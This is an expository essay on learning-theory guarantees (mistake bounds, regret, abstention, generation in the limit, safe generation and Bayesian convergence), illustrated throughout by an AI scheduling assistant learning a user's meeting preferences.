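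A mistake bound limits how many mistakes a learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone points out that a sequence could repeat one example any number of times before showing the learner examples it cannot yet handle. A scheduling assistant could be right about coffee invitations for three years and then make its first mistake on a hospital appointment. Ten mistakes is an excellent record if the user only misses ten coffees, but a missed hospital appointment counts the same toward the bound as a missed coffee.

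Because the bound is logarithmic, it stays fairly small even for enormous classes. A finite automaton, for example, reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it depending on the state it ends in. If there are two possible symbols, each state is defined by two successor states and an accept-or-reject label, so there are at most 1,000^2,000 × 2^1,000 automata with 1,000 states and a fixed starting state. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 20,900, so the halving algorithm makes at most about 21,000 mistakes.

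A small mistake bound doesn't limit how much computing a learner must do between mistakes. No computer could run the algorithm, because the number of automata taking part in the first vote has about 6,300 digits. A method that avoids the vote might be faster, but there is good reason to doubt that an efficient one exists for automata in general. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that an efficient method for predicting all finite automata from random examples would also break the RSA cipher, which cryptographers believe to be secure.

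### Two measures of a class

Some infinite classes are learnable, even though the logarithm of the number of candidates gives no bound for them. Whether an infinite class is learnable depends on the standard of learning, and two measures each determine learnability under one standard.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of examples for which every possible pattern of answers matches some candidate in the class. Take again the user who accepts meetings from some unknown time of day onwards, with this threshold between 9:00 and 17:00. The class of all such thresholds has dimension 1, because the user may accept or refuse a meeting at noon, depending on the threshold, but under no threshold would the user accept the earlier of two meetings and refuse the later one. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced)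 Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) states that the VC dimension determines, up to a constant factor, how many random examples PAC learning needs.

The assistant can easily learn this user's threshold from random requests. It can take the earliest start time she has accepted as its estimate, so it errs only on times between the true threshold and that estimate. If at least one request it learns from is among the 1% of all requests with start times just after the true threshold, its error rate is at most 1%. The chance that m requests all miss this range is 0.99^m, which drops below 5% at 299 requests, or three weeks of mail.

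The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force. Its definition uses a mistake tree, which lists a first request, then a next request for each possible answer, and so on. The tree is complete to depth d if each of its 2^d sequences of answers agrees with some candidate, and the dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree. An adversary can force d mistakes by following such a tree and always giving the answer the learner did not predict.

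Littlestone proved that for a finite class of dimension d, no adversary can force the best learner to make more than d mistakes. That learner predicts the answer that would leave the remaining candidates with the larger dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, because if the candidates left by each answer had dimension d, their trees could be joined under the current request to make a complete tree of depth d + 1, which contradicts the definition of d.

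If start times can be arbitrarily close together, the thresholds have complete trees of every depth, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Each tree starts with a request for 13:00, followed by 11:00 after an acceptance or 15:00 after a refusal, and each further request falls in the middle of the remaining gap. Every finite sequence of answers fits some threshold, so the adversary never has to stop.

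If the calendar allows only whole minutes, the eight hours contain 480 start times and 481 possible thresholds, so halving makes at most eight mistakes. Unlimited mistakes therefore require unlimited precision, which no real calendar has. The example still shows that success on random data does not imply a mistake bound. A mistake bound does imply that success on random data is possible, because a learner with such a bound can be turned into a PAC learner by a method Littlestone describes.

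### When no candidate is right

Halving breaks down if the class is misspecified or the user is inconsistent, because her answers may eventually eliminate every candidate. Regret is a more forgiving measure, since it compares the learner with the best candidate in hindsight. If the learner has made M(T) mistakes after T requests and candidate h would have made M(h, T), the regret is

R(T) = M(T) − min M(h, T),

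where the minimum is over all candidates h. A learner has vanishing average regret if R(T)/T falls towards zero, or below it, on every sequence.

The contrarian user makes every forecast of a deterministic learner wrong, while the better of "always accept" and "always refuse" is wrong at most half the time, so no deterministic learner can achieve this. A learner that chooses its predictions at random, giving more weight to candidates with better records, can keep its expected regret below the square root of (T/2) ln |H|. With 1,024 profiles and 10,000 requests, the bound is about 186 extra mistakes, or fewer than two per hundred requests. After a million requests, it is fewer than two per thousand.

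This guarantee requires neither a correct profile nor a consistent user, so it fits real people better than the other standards do. But it is only as good as the best candidate profile. If that profile is wrong about one request in ten, the assistant may be wrong slightly more often than that indefinitely. A single disaster also barely changes an average taken over thousands of routine requests, although researchers have defined versions of regret that treat catastrophes separately for learners that can ask for help.

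### Abstaining instead of guessing

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a standard under which the learner must, for each example, either give an answer accurate to within ε or abstain. When it abstains, it observes the true answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of abstentions must stay below a bound fixed in advance.

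Their first illustration is a route-finding agent that knows the map but not the cost of each stretch. It takes the middle of three routes and fits an estimate to the costs it observes. The estimate puts the top route at 14 and the middle route at 13, so the agent keeps taking the middle route forever, even though the top route's true cost is 12. A learner that separates the costs it can deduce from those it cannot would find that it cannot yet deduce the top route's cost, and would try that route.

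For a finite class H without noise, the learner can choose to answer only when all remaining candidates agree. Each abstention then eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times, or 1,023 times for a class of 1,024 profiles.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that this bound is tight for a class equivalent to the users with limits. An adversary starts with request 1,023, which only one profile accepts. The assistant abstains and the user refuses, which rules out that profile. Each request from 1,022 down to 1 then rules out one more profile in the same way. An assistant that may never be wrong can therefore need 1,023 abstentions, while one that always guesses can learn the same class with at most ten mistakes. If every request were of this kind, the abstentions would last about ten weeks.

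Allowing a few mistakes sharply reduces the number of abstentions. In the simplest method that Sayedi and colleagues describe, the assistant abstains if at least 32 profiles, the square root of 1,024, disagree with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. Each abstention before the first mistake eliminates at least 32 profiles, and a mistake leaves fewer than 32. The assistant therefore abstains at most 64 times, and a refinement lowers this limit to about 45. With k mistakes allowed, the general bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions, so allowing four mistakes lowers it to 20. However, the method doesn't control where the mistakes occur, so any of the four could involve the hospital.

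Structure in the class can also reduce the number of abstentions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might abstain on all of them. But there are only 90 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so a learner that eliminates candidate pairs abstains fewer than 90 times.

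An assistant needs more observations to learn about inconsistent users. Suppose a user accepts a certain kind of request with a fixed probability. Under Li and colleagues' bound for a biased coin, learning this probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 observations. The assistant would have to abstain that many times for this one kind of request.

| Guarantee | Bound known in advance? | Can the learner tell it has converged? | Errors during learning limited? |
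|---|---|---|---|
| Identification in the limit | No | Not in general | No |
| Finite identification | No | Yes, when it announces its answer | Only if it does nothing until then |
| PAC learning | Yes, on the number of examples | Only that it is probably accurate enough | No |
| Mistake bound | Yes, on total mistakes | Not in general | In number, but not in timing or severity |
| Vanishing average regret | Usually, on how fast the average falls | No | Only relative to the best candidate |
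| Knows what it knows | Yes, on abstentions | Yes, for each answer it gives | Yes, to none, except with probability δ |

### The cost of computing the best mistake bound

A designer who wants to promise as few mistakes as possible needs to know the Littlestone dimension of the class. The dimension is hard to compute, even from a table of the whole class with a row for each request and a column for each candidate. Straightforward methods take time of order n^(log n), where n is the size of the table. If n is 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, or about 10^30.

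Approximation is hard too. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017) showed that approximating either dimension within some constant factor takes almost as long as computing it exactly. Manurangsi later proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than log n. Always outputting 1 already gives a factor of about log n, so polynomial-time algorithms can do little better. Both results rest on unproven but widely used assumptions about how long certain logical problems take to solve.

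*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) applies these results to language models. It treats the safe responses to forbidden requests as a finite class, and a model generating text as a learner that predicts, token by token, what belongs in the safe response. Since nobody can efficiently approximate the dimension of this class, the paper concludes that nobody can predict how many mistakes the model will make. It considers this an advantage because attackers would face the same difficulty as responsible users. The argument assumes that a user can reach the model only through its prompt and can check single tokens, but doesn't know the safe responses.

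The hardness results support a weaker conclusion, that no fast method works for every class. They don't establish whether any particular developer's class is hard. Halving always caps the number of mistakes at the logarithm of the number of candidates, even if nobody computes the dimension. For the users with limits, that cap is the best possible. Attackers don't need the dimension either, because they can try prompts until one works. In one of the paper's tests, a false hint made GPT-4o give the wrong answer. Spelda and Stritecky attribute this to the hint's author already knowing the safe response.

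Their tests are also too few and too loosely connected to the theory to support the prediction. They consist of a handful of single prompts, and the mistake bound of 13 for one safe sentence comes from counting its tokens. A class with a Littlestone dimension of 13 must contain at least 2^13, or 8,192, different candidates, and the length of one sentence is no evidence that the class is that large.

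For the scheduling assistant, the hardness results matter only if its designer wants the smallest possible cap for an irregular class. Spelda and Stritecky suggest that agents that cannot predict one another should learn from experience with vanishing average regret. That is reasonable advice for improving over time, but it does not cap serious errors during learning.

### Whether convergence can justify acting now

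The case against relying on convergence in the limit has four premises:

1. A guarantee justifies acting on a model today only if it limits the harm that today's actions can do.
2. Convergence in the limit is compatible with any behaviour at all up to any given date.
3. In general, no procedure can detect that convergence has already happened.
4. Some of the actions available to the assistant can do serious harm that nobody can undo.

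It follows that convergence in the limit does not by itself justify letting the assistant take those actions on any particular day.

Convergence is compatible with any early behaviour. A learner that identifies the user in the limit still does so if its first 10,000 guesses are replaced with random ones. The same change adds at most 10,000 mistakes to a learner's regret, and their contribution to the average shrinks to zero as requests accumulate. Vanishing average regret alone therefore protects the user on a given day no better than convergence does. The altered learner would not, however, meet a guarantee of at most ten mistakes. An assistant that had to wait for convergence before acting would never act, because it could not detect that it had converged.

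The first premise is the easiest to dispute, because designers can have good reasons to act besides a theorem. For example, they can reasonably place some trust in an assistant that has correctly predicted the user's last 500 replies. That trust is based on the record and on the assumption that next week's requests will resemble last month's, and a theorem about the limit doesn't add to it.

The strongest reply is that most adaptations are low-stakes and reversible. If an assistant wrongly infers that its user prefers short answers, she can ask for a longer one and lose only a few seconds. Requiring a proof before every such change would make the assistant useless, and it often learns from its errors. The reply seems right for adaptations like these, and it is consistent with the four premises, since the fourth concerns only actions that can do serious harm.

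However, the adaptation is justified in these cases because errors do little harm, and an assistant with no convergence theorem would be equally justified in trying shorter answers. Someone also has to decide beforehand which errors do little harm, and that judgement is itself a model of the person. A shorter answer about medicines, for example, may leave out a warning that matters to the user. Errors can also be reversed only if somebody notices them. If the assistant declines a colleague's invitations for two months, he may stop sending them, and the user's calendar won't show what she missed.

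At the other extreme, Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that for potential existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". He is writing about the worst case of a self-improving superintelligence. Partial safety is possible and useful for a scheduling assistant, because its designer can set different standards for different requests. The assistant could guess freely about coffee meetings, making at most ten mistakes if the class is realizable, and abstain on anything medical unless all the remaining profiles agree.

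Even the rule of never guessing fails if the class is misspecified. Li and colleagues still require the cap on abstentions to hold when this happens, but not the accuracy of the answers, and they leave learning outside the class as an open problem. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) studies a version of the framework for that setting. Suppose the hospital's offer is request 900, and the user refuses demanding requests in general but would accept this one. Once she has refused request 600, every remaining profile has a limit below 600, so they all predict that she would refuse request 900. The assistant would decline the operation without abstaining. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the assistant send every medical request to the user, whatever the profiles predicted.

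## Acting acceptably without identifying the person

An assistant that proposes meetings for its user only needs to keep finding ones she would accept, which doesn't require knowing everything she would accept. Kleinberg and Mullainathan formalized this weaker goal as generation in the limit. They proved that a learner can achieve it for every countable class of infinite languages, including classes in which no learner can identify the correct language.

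### Producing examples without naming the rule

As in Gold's game, the adversary reveals a target language K one example at a time. After each example, the learner outputs a string that has not yet appeared, instead of naming a candidate language. It gets no feedback on whether the string belongs to K. The learner generates in the limit if, after some finite time, every string it outputs belongs to K. Every candidate language must be infinite, because the learner would run out of new strings in a finite one.

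Suppose that every possible meeting is numbered with an integer, and that higher numbers are more convenient for the user. She accepts either every meeting numbered −n or higher, for some whole number n, or all meetings. No assistant can identify her from acceptances alone, because the user who accepts all meetings has no tell-tale set, just as in the class of users with limits.

Generation is trivial in this class because every user who accepts a meeting also accepts all the higher-numbered ones. The assistant proposes the meeting numbered one higher than the highest the user has accepted. Every proposal is therefore right, even though the assistant never learns whether she has a limit.

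Most classes have no such obvious pattern, and the general algorithm looks for small candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a candidate critical if it fits every example so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also fits. After t examples, the learner considers the first t candidates, takes the last critical one, and outputs the first string in it that has not yet appeared.

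This works because any candidate listed before K that lacks one of K's strings is eventually ruled out, when that string appears. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so from some time onwards all the earlier survivors contain K, which makes K critical. By definition, any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of K. The last critical candidate is therefore K or a subset of it, and all its strings are acceptable. A program may be unable to check whether one infinite set contains another, so the computable version compares candidates only on the first m strings and raises m until it finds a string to output.

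In the meeting example, the list might start with "everything" and continue with the lower limits 0, −1, −2 and so on. If the lowest accepted meeting so far is −3 and the learner has got far enough down the list, the last critical candidate is "from −3 upward". If the user accepts everything, the last critical candidate keeps changing forever, but every proposal drawn from it is acceptable.

But the outputs may cover very little of what the user would like. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their learner may draw on thinner and thinner subsets of the target. An assistant could satisfy the theorem by only proposing coffee with one colleague, each time on a new date. In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) measure the share of the target that a generator covers. They let the generator make mistakes forever, provided that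 their frequency falls to zero. When the adversary withholds almost all of the target, their algorithm's coverage approaches one, while the best known guarantee for generators that eventually stop making mistakes approaches zero.

### Outputs that every candidate accepts

For a finite class, the learner can output strings that belong to every candidate consistent with the strings it has seen. Some groups of candidates may have only finitely many strings in common. But the consistent candidates all contain every string seen so far, so once the learner has seen more distinct strings than the largest finite overlap, these candidates must share infinitely many. It can then generate from their intersection forever without a mistake. For example, if the candidates are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings, the learner can output even-length strings from the start.

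For every finite class, some number of examples is therefore enough, although that number may be impossible to compute. According to Anastasopoulos and colleagues, Arenas and co-authors (2025) show that even simple classes of formal languages can require more examples than any computable bound.

If the class is realizable, an output that belongs to every surviving candidate is acceptable now, whichever candidate is right. But an infinite class may have no such output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a class in which each target consists of an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11, ..., plus any finite set of extra integers. The examples seen so far might all be extras, so no unseen integer belongs to every surviving candidate. The learner can still generate in the limit by taking the two largest numbers so far, i and j, and outputting j + (j − i). This is right once all the extras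 have appeared, but the learner can never tell that they have.

Before that point, every output can be wrong. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, consider the class of languages that each contain everything except some finite set. The general algorithm generates from this class in the limit. But for any number of rounds T, the excluded set might be exactly the strings the learner outputs in those rounds, so all T outputs would be wrong. Similarly, an assistant's first thousand proposals could all be unacceptable to a user who would accept almost anything else.

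A low error rate doesn't require the learner to eventually stop making mistakes, either. In another of their examples, the strings come in blocks of size one, two, three and so on, and each language omits at most one string from each block. No learner generates from this class in the limit, because every new block can bring another mistake. But if a learner works through ever larger blocks, the fraction of its outputs that are mistakes goes to zero, at a rate that holds for every target language.

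### A harmful set to avoid

Anastasopoulos and colleagues add a harmful language H, which the adversary picks from a second list. Every string in K and H eventually appears, labelled with the language it came from. The two languages can overlap. For example, a user may accept a meeting that would do her serious harm. The safe strings are those in K but not in H, written K \ H. If there are infinitely many, a safe generator must eventually output only new safe strings. If there are finitely many or none, it must eventually stop generating strings and output a special symbol instead.

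The counterexample with the negative integers showed that safe identification, the task of naming K \ H, is impossible in general. Uncertainty about which strings are harmful also undermines Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm. Its proof requires that examples never contradict the target, but an example from K that later turns out to be harmful contradicts K \ H as soon as it appears.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues then argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. Suppose that a safe generator exists and an identifier uses it to find K from positive data. For any two candidates A and B that fit the examples, the identifier simulates a game in which A is the target and B is the harmful set, and gives the generator strings from both. If the generator returns a string that is in A but not in B, A is not a subset of B. If it returns no string, the identifier takes A to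 be a subset of B. The identifier sorts the candidates so that each comes before any other candidate that contains it, and picks the one at the front. K then stays ahead of its supersets, and everything ahead of K is supposed to be eliminated eventually.

The last step fails. Suppose the user in the meeting example accepts everything, and less convenient meetings turn up slowly. Some candidate with a lower limit always fits the record and comes ahead of the true answer. Each such candidate is eventually ruled out, but another replaces it, so the identifier never outputs the right one. A better generator wouldn't help. The imaginary games involve only candidates the identifier already has, so they provide no information about the user, and Gold's theorem applies even when the learner is given every subset relation on its list.

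The sorting method also fails when the first candidate has only finitely many strings that the second lacks. The generator must then stop producing strings, even though the first candidate is not a subset of the second. Anastasopoulos and colleagues set this case aside in a footnote.

Their theorem assumes a generator that works for all collections. No such generator exists, so the theorem is trivially true as worded, and the impossibility of safe generation needs a separate proof. Such errors are not rare in this young field. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026), a library of machine-checkable proofs, catalogues 405 claims from 30 papers. It lists 14 as inconsistent or contradicted as stated, and five more as underspecified or having a gap in the proof.

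### The duty to fall silent

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also give a direct proof that the task is impossible, even for a learner that can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that always reports correctly whether one language has any strings that another lacks. At each stage of the proof, the safe set appears to be infinite, so the learner must eventually output something. The adversary then reveals more strings, and in the end K lies entirely inside H, so silence was the only correct output. The proof doesn't establish whether the task would be possible if the learner were not required to fall silent.

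For some classes, the task would be easier without the duty to fall silent when safe meetings run out. Suppose that, in the meeting example, the assistant already knows that every meeting numbered 0 or above is harmful. If the user's lower limit is −n, only finitely many meetings are safe, so the assistant must eventually fall silent. When it does, the adversary reveals that she also accepts the next meeting down. If this goes on forever, she accepts everything, infinitely many meetings are safe, and the assistant has wrongly fallen silent infinitely often. Without the duty, it could propose the meeting one below the lowest number shown so far, which is eventually safe whenever infinitely many safe meetings exist.

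Other classes remain impossible without the duty. Suppose the possible morning meetings form one infinite numbered list and the afternoon meetings another. The user accepts every morning meeting, no evening meetings, and either the first n afternoon meetings or all of them. The harmful set contains every evening meeting and either the first n morning meetings or all of them.

The adversary first imitates a user for whom the first afternoon meeting is the only acceptable one in the afternoon and the first morning meeting is the only harmful one in the morning. Once that afternoon meeting has appeared, all the new safe meetings are in the morning, so the assistant must eventually propose one. The adversary then reveals that the second morning meeting is harmful and the second afternoon meeting is acceptable, and continues in the same way. If the assistant stops proposing morning meetings at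 some stage, it fails on the user the adversary is imitating at that stage. If it never stops, every morning meeting is eventually revealed as harmful, and the assistant has made infinitely many harmful proposals. Infinitely many safe meetings exist at every stage and in the limit, so the assistant is never required to fall silent.

The duty therefore explains only part of the hardness. Removing it would also make the standard less safe, because a learner with no safe output left could then output anything, including harmful strings. Letting the learner stay silent at any time would instead make safety trivial, because the learner could avoid all harm by never proposing anything. A useful standard has to limit both harmful outputs and unnecessary silence, much as the abstention framework limits wrong answers and abstentions.

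### Where safe generation is possible

Anastasopoulos and colleagues identify three conditions under which a learner can generate safely in the limit:

- **Plenty of safe strings for every pair.** Every possible target has infinitely many strings outside every possible harmful set. The learner combines a cautiously small guess at K with a cautiously large guess at H.
- **Identifiable languages and an oracle.** Both lists are identifiable, and the learner can ask an oracle whether a difference is empty. Finite differences would again need separate treatment.
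- **A finite overlap.** Only finitely many strings in K are harmful, even if H itself is infinite.

The first condition works because over-generalizing about what is harmful is safe as long as enough strings remain. A learner that always uses the first candidate for H that fits the examples eventually settles on H or on a set that contains it. If it settles on a larger set, it has failed to identify H, but it only avoids more strings than necessary. The morning and afternoon example violates the first condition because a user who accepts only n afternoon meetings has finitely many safe options if all mornings are harmful.

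If K and H share only finitely many strings, a generator could ignore H, because it must output strings that have not yet appeared, and after some finite time every harmful string in K has appeared. The assistant would then become safe only once the record contained every harmful meeting that the user would have accepted. That is tolerable if a designer supplies the harmful examples from a list, but not if the assistant discovers them by booking the meetings.

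### Fewer mistakes, less memory and false examples

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, limit the total number of unacceptable outputs. For a finite class of candidate languages, their learner gives each candidate a weight of 1 and outputs the new string with the greatest total weight among the candidates that contain it. When the next example arrives, the learner sets the weight of every candidate that lacks it to zero. It doubles the weight of candidates that contain the example but not its last output, because that output was a mistake if one of them is the target.

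The total weight never rises. The candidates that supported the learner's output had at least as much total weight as those that supported the example that followed, so the candidates that drop out weigh at least as much as those that double. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true candidate, which reaches 2^M after M mistakes but can never exceed the starting total of |H|, the number of candidates. M is therefore at most log₂ |H|. With 1,024 candidate users, the assistant makes at most ten unacceptable proposals, even if nobody tells it which ones were unacceptable.

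For an infinite list, the cap on mistakes depends on the target's position i and is at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72. The learner would make at most 60 mistakes for a user at position one million. Since the cap is lower for earlier positions, a designer can best protect the most plausible kinds of user by listing them first. But for some classes, any learner that stops making mistakes as early as previous algorithms guarantee must make a number of mistakes proportional to i. A learner that makes few mistakes can still make one late. If two candidates share exactly n strings, the adversary can show those first and force a mistake at step n + 1.

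Lack of feedback can lead to more mistakes in infinite classes. Li, Raman and Tewari prove that, for a class of Littlestone dimension d, a generator can keep its mistakes over T rounds within a constant multiple of d log(1 + T/d), and that about that many are unavoidable for some classes. This number grows slowly but without limit as T increases, whereas a predictor that sees the right answers can keep its mistakes below a fixed number.

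*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a generator that sees only the current example can still succeed on every countable class, provided it may output an infinite set of strings each time and no example repeats infinitely often. However, limited memory can reduce how much of the target it covers. With five candidates and no memory, the generator's sets are guaranteed to cover only one sixth of the target, even when coverage is highest. Adding a window of the most recent examples, of any length, doesn't improve this worst-case figure. Letting the generator choose one example to keep raises it to one third, and letting it keep three raises it to the whole target. An assistant's context window resembles the window of recent examples, and its saved profile resembles the examples the generator chooses to keep, though the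 theorem is about worst-case sequences of strings.

False examples matter more when the designer wants a deadline for the last mistake that does not depend on the order of the examples. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, show that under this requirement one false example can make generation impossible for some classes. Any finite number of further false examples makes it impossible for no additional classes. Generation remains possible for countable classes with any finite number of false examples.

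A calendar can also contain the assistant's own mistakes, since meetings it books without asking look like meetings the user chose. Researchers call this replay. The *GenLimitLib* library contains a proof that replay can make a deterministic generator fail with only three candidate sets, if each output has to be one of those sets and must eventually lie inside the target.

### From strings to people

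These theorems apply to an assistant only when it can choose what to propose. If a colleague asks for a call at seven in the evening, the assistant has to answer that request, not an easier one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, where somebody else chooses how each output begins, but every candidate must have infinitely many valid continuations. This may suit an assistant that drafts replies, since a reply can be worded in many acceptable ways, but a decision to accept or decline has only two possible answers.

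The theorems also assume a fixed target. If the user changes her mind, meetings she used to accept may rule out the correct model of what she accepts now. After a single change, the guarantee for countable classes still holds, because her outdated acceptances are only a finite number of false examples. If her preferences keep drifting, the theorems don't apply, because there is no fixed target.

A generator that succeeds on every possible order of examples, including the worst case, also succeeds on whatever order a real calendar produces, provided that everything acceptable eventually appears. By contrast, an impossibility proof shows only that the assistant would fail for some user and some order of examples. Real users also object to bad proposals, which could make their assistants' task easier than the one in the theorems.

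Like a mistake bound, the models don't distinguish degrees of harm, since a string is either in H or not. Anastasopoulos and colleagues suggest that defining harm too broadly can itself make safe generation intractable, so there is reason to reserve H for serious harms. An assistant could then treat an unwanted coffee as an ordinary mistake. But safe generation is guaranteed only in the limit, so serious harm is possible before then.

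## When Bayesian beliefs about a person converge

Some participants in AI alignment forums argue that a system which learns human values will converge on them because of how it is designed. Such a system assumes that it should act on human values and that its knowledge of them is incomplete, so it has a reason to keep learning. If it starts from a reasonable prior and updates on evidence by Bayes' rule, its beliefs should approach the truth. One version of the argument adds that large language models already supply a detailed prior about human values, and that training such a model approximates Bayesian learning.

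The argument needs four premises:

1. The system treats human values as unknown and tries to act on whatever they turn out to be.
2. Its prior gives the true account of those values a positive probability.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, or by a close enough approximation.
4. The evidence it receives favours the true account over every rival.

A system designed to learn human values may still fail to learn them, depending on its prior, how it updates and the evidence it receives. The relevant theorems are about probability distributions over sequences of observations. Applying them to a person is an interpretation, and it requires each candidate model of her to assign a probability to everything the system might observe her do.

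### Independent requests

The most direct support for the argument is posterior consistency, the result that the posterior probability of the true candidate approaches one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) states it for a countable class, one whose members can be put in a list. The candidates must all be different distributions, the true one must have a positive prior, and the observations must be independent draws from it. The posterior then converges on the truth with probability one, and from some time onwards the true candidate is always the most probable.

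Take again the two candidate users who accept nine in ten and two in ten afternoon requests, and call them easygoing and reluctant. This time, the scheduling assistant's prior gives the easygoing user a probability of only 1%. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in her favour by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. After nine acceptances and one refusal, the odds are

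(1/99) × 4.5⁹ × (1/8) ≈ 955,

so the posterior probability of the easygoing user is about 99.9%. A worse prior delays this result but doesn't prevent it. If the prior had been one in a million, ten more requests with the same mix of answers would have raised the posterior above 99.9%.

The speed of convergence depends on how much the candidates' predictions differ. If the user is easygoing, the odds in favour of the easygoing candidate grow by a factor of about 3.1 per request on average. The logarithm of this factor is the relative entropy between the two candidates, which measures how much better the true candidate predicts the data than its rival does. The theorem gives no rate. If two candidates differ only in their predictions about medical appointments, the odds between them don't change until one comes up.

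The proof relies on a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. If we draw the true candidate at random from the prior, the posterior converges on it with probability one. The candidates for which convergence fails must therefore have a total prior probability of zero. In a countable class, this means convergence holds for every candidate with a positive prior.

### What replaces the tell-tale condition

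Posterior consistency may seem to contradict Gold's theorem. The class of users with limits, together with the user who accepts everything, is countable, so a prior can give every user in it positive probability, such as one half for "everything", a quarter for a limit of 1, an eighth for a limit of 2 and so on. Yet no learner can identify this class from acceptances alone, because the user who accepts everything has no tell-tale set.

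This happens because each Bayesian candidate specifies how often different requests should appear, which Gold's framework leaves out. Suppose the assistant gives equal prior probability to limits of 50 and 100, and under each candidate the accepted requests are spread evenly up to the limit. An accepted request numbered 50 or below is twice as probable if the limit is 50. Ten such requests in a row raise the odds for that limit to 1,024 to one.

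The adversary in Gold's game defeats a learner by repeating requests in longer and longer runs. If the accepted requests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, such records have probability zero, so a learner can fail on them and still have a consistent posterior.

The tell-tale condition therefore restricts how the candidates can nest inside one another but allows the examples to come in any order. The Bayesian condition allows any countable class, however its members nest, but requires the examples to follow the probabilities that the true candidate assigns to them. Requests on a real calendar may well not meet this requirement. If colleagues rarely send anyone a request numbered above 50, the odds of 1,024 to one result from a false assumption about the colleagues, and the user might still accept request 80.

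Tell-tales can't make up for a prior of zero, either. Request 100 is a tell-tale for the user whose limit is 100. But an assistant that gave this limit a prior of zero would never settle on it, even after she accepted request 100.

### When requests are not independent draws

Real requests are not independent draws from one fixed distribution. A user may be more willing to accept meetings in her first week at a company, or less willing after several late evenings. Then the posterior probability of the truth may never approach one, even if the class contains it.

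Bengio and colleagues construct an example with two candidates that differ only in their first prediction. In scheduling terms, the true candidate assigns a probability of 1/10 to the user accepting the first request, while the rival assigns a probability of 1. Both assign a probability of 1/2 to her accepting each later request. If each candidate has a prior of 1/2 and the user accepts the first request, the posterior of the true candidate drops to 1/11. It stays there forever, because no later answer favours either candidate.

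They also prove a limit on such bad luck. For any δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of one half, for example, there is at least a 90% chance that it never falls below 5%. This result holds for any countable class that gives the truth a positive prior, however the observations depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues use it to bound the probability of harm. But it only ensures that the assistant keeps giving the true model some probability, and the assistant may remain confident in a wrong one.

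### Classes too large to list

An uncountable class has too many candidates to list, such as one for every acceptance rate between zero and one. If the prior is spread evenly over these rates, each exact rate has probability zero, so the posterior can at best concentrate near the true rate. This usually happens in classes described by a few adjustable numbers. Under smoothness conditions, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees this concentration, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

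For larger classes, Doob's theorem still applies, but the exceptions it allows, whose total prior probability is zero, may now include the actual user. Bengio and colleagues call characterizing the truths for which the posterior converges "a delicate problem" and cite papers by David Freedman from the 1960s and his 1986 paper with Persi Diaconis.

An assistant's beliefs about a user can go wrong even in a simple case. Suppose the user answers each request by tossing a fair coin, and no request repeats. The assistant puts half of its prior on users who answer at random, with all acceptance rates equally likely. It puts the other half on users who have a fixed answer to every request, with all patterns of answers equally likely.

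After she has accepted 50 of 100 requests, her exact record has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ under the users with fixed answers taken together, and about an eighth of that under the random users taken together, because many of the random users have the wrong rate. The assistant is now 89% sure that she has fixed answers, and after 10,000 evenly split requests it is about 99% sure. Every record, however long, matches some fixed pattern. If the class had contained only finitely many patterns, her coin tosses would almost certainly have soon contradicted them all.

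The assistant's predictions remain sound, since the next new request has about an even chance with either kind of user. But the assistant is wrongly almost certain that the user would give the same answer if asked twice.

### Merging of predictions

For many purposes, accurate predictions are enough, and they require weaker conditions. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two sets of beliefs about the future merge under a condition called absolute continuity. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the definitions. Let P be the true distribution of the user's behaviour and Q the assistant's beliefs about it. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event.

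If absolute continuity holds, the distance between P and Q's predictions, given the record so far, goes to zero with P-probability one. The theorem doesn't require independent observations. For a countable class, a positive prior on the truth is sufficient, because Q is then a weighted average of the candidates, and

Q(event) ≥ (prior of the truth) × P(event)

for every event. In the example with the unlucky first request, the posterior of the truth stays at 1/11, but the assistant's predictions are perfect from the second request onwards.

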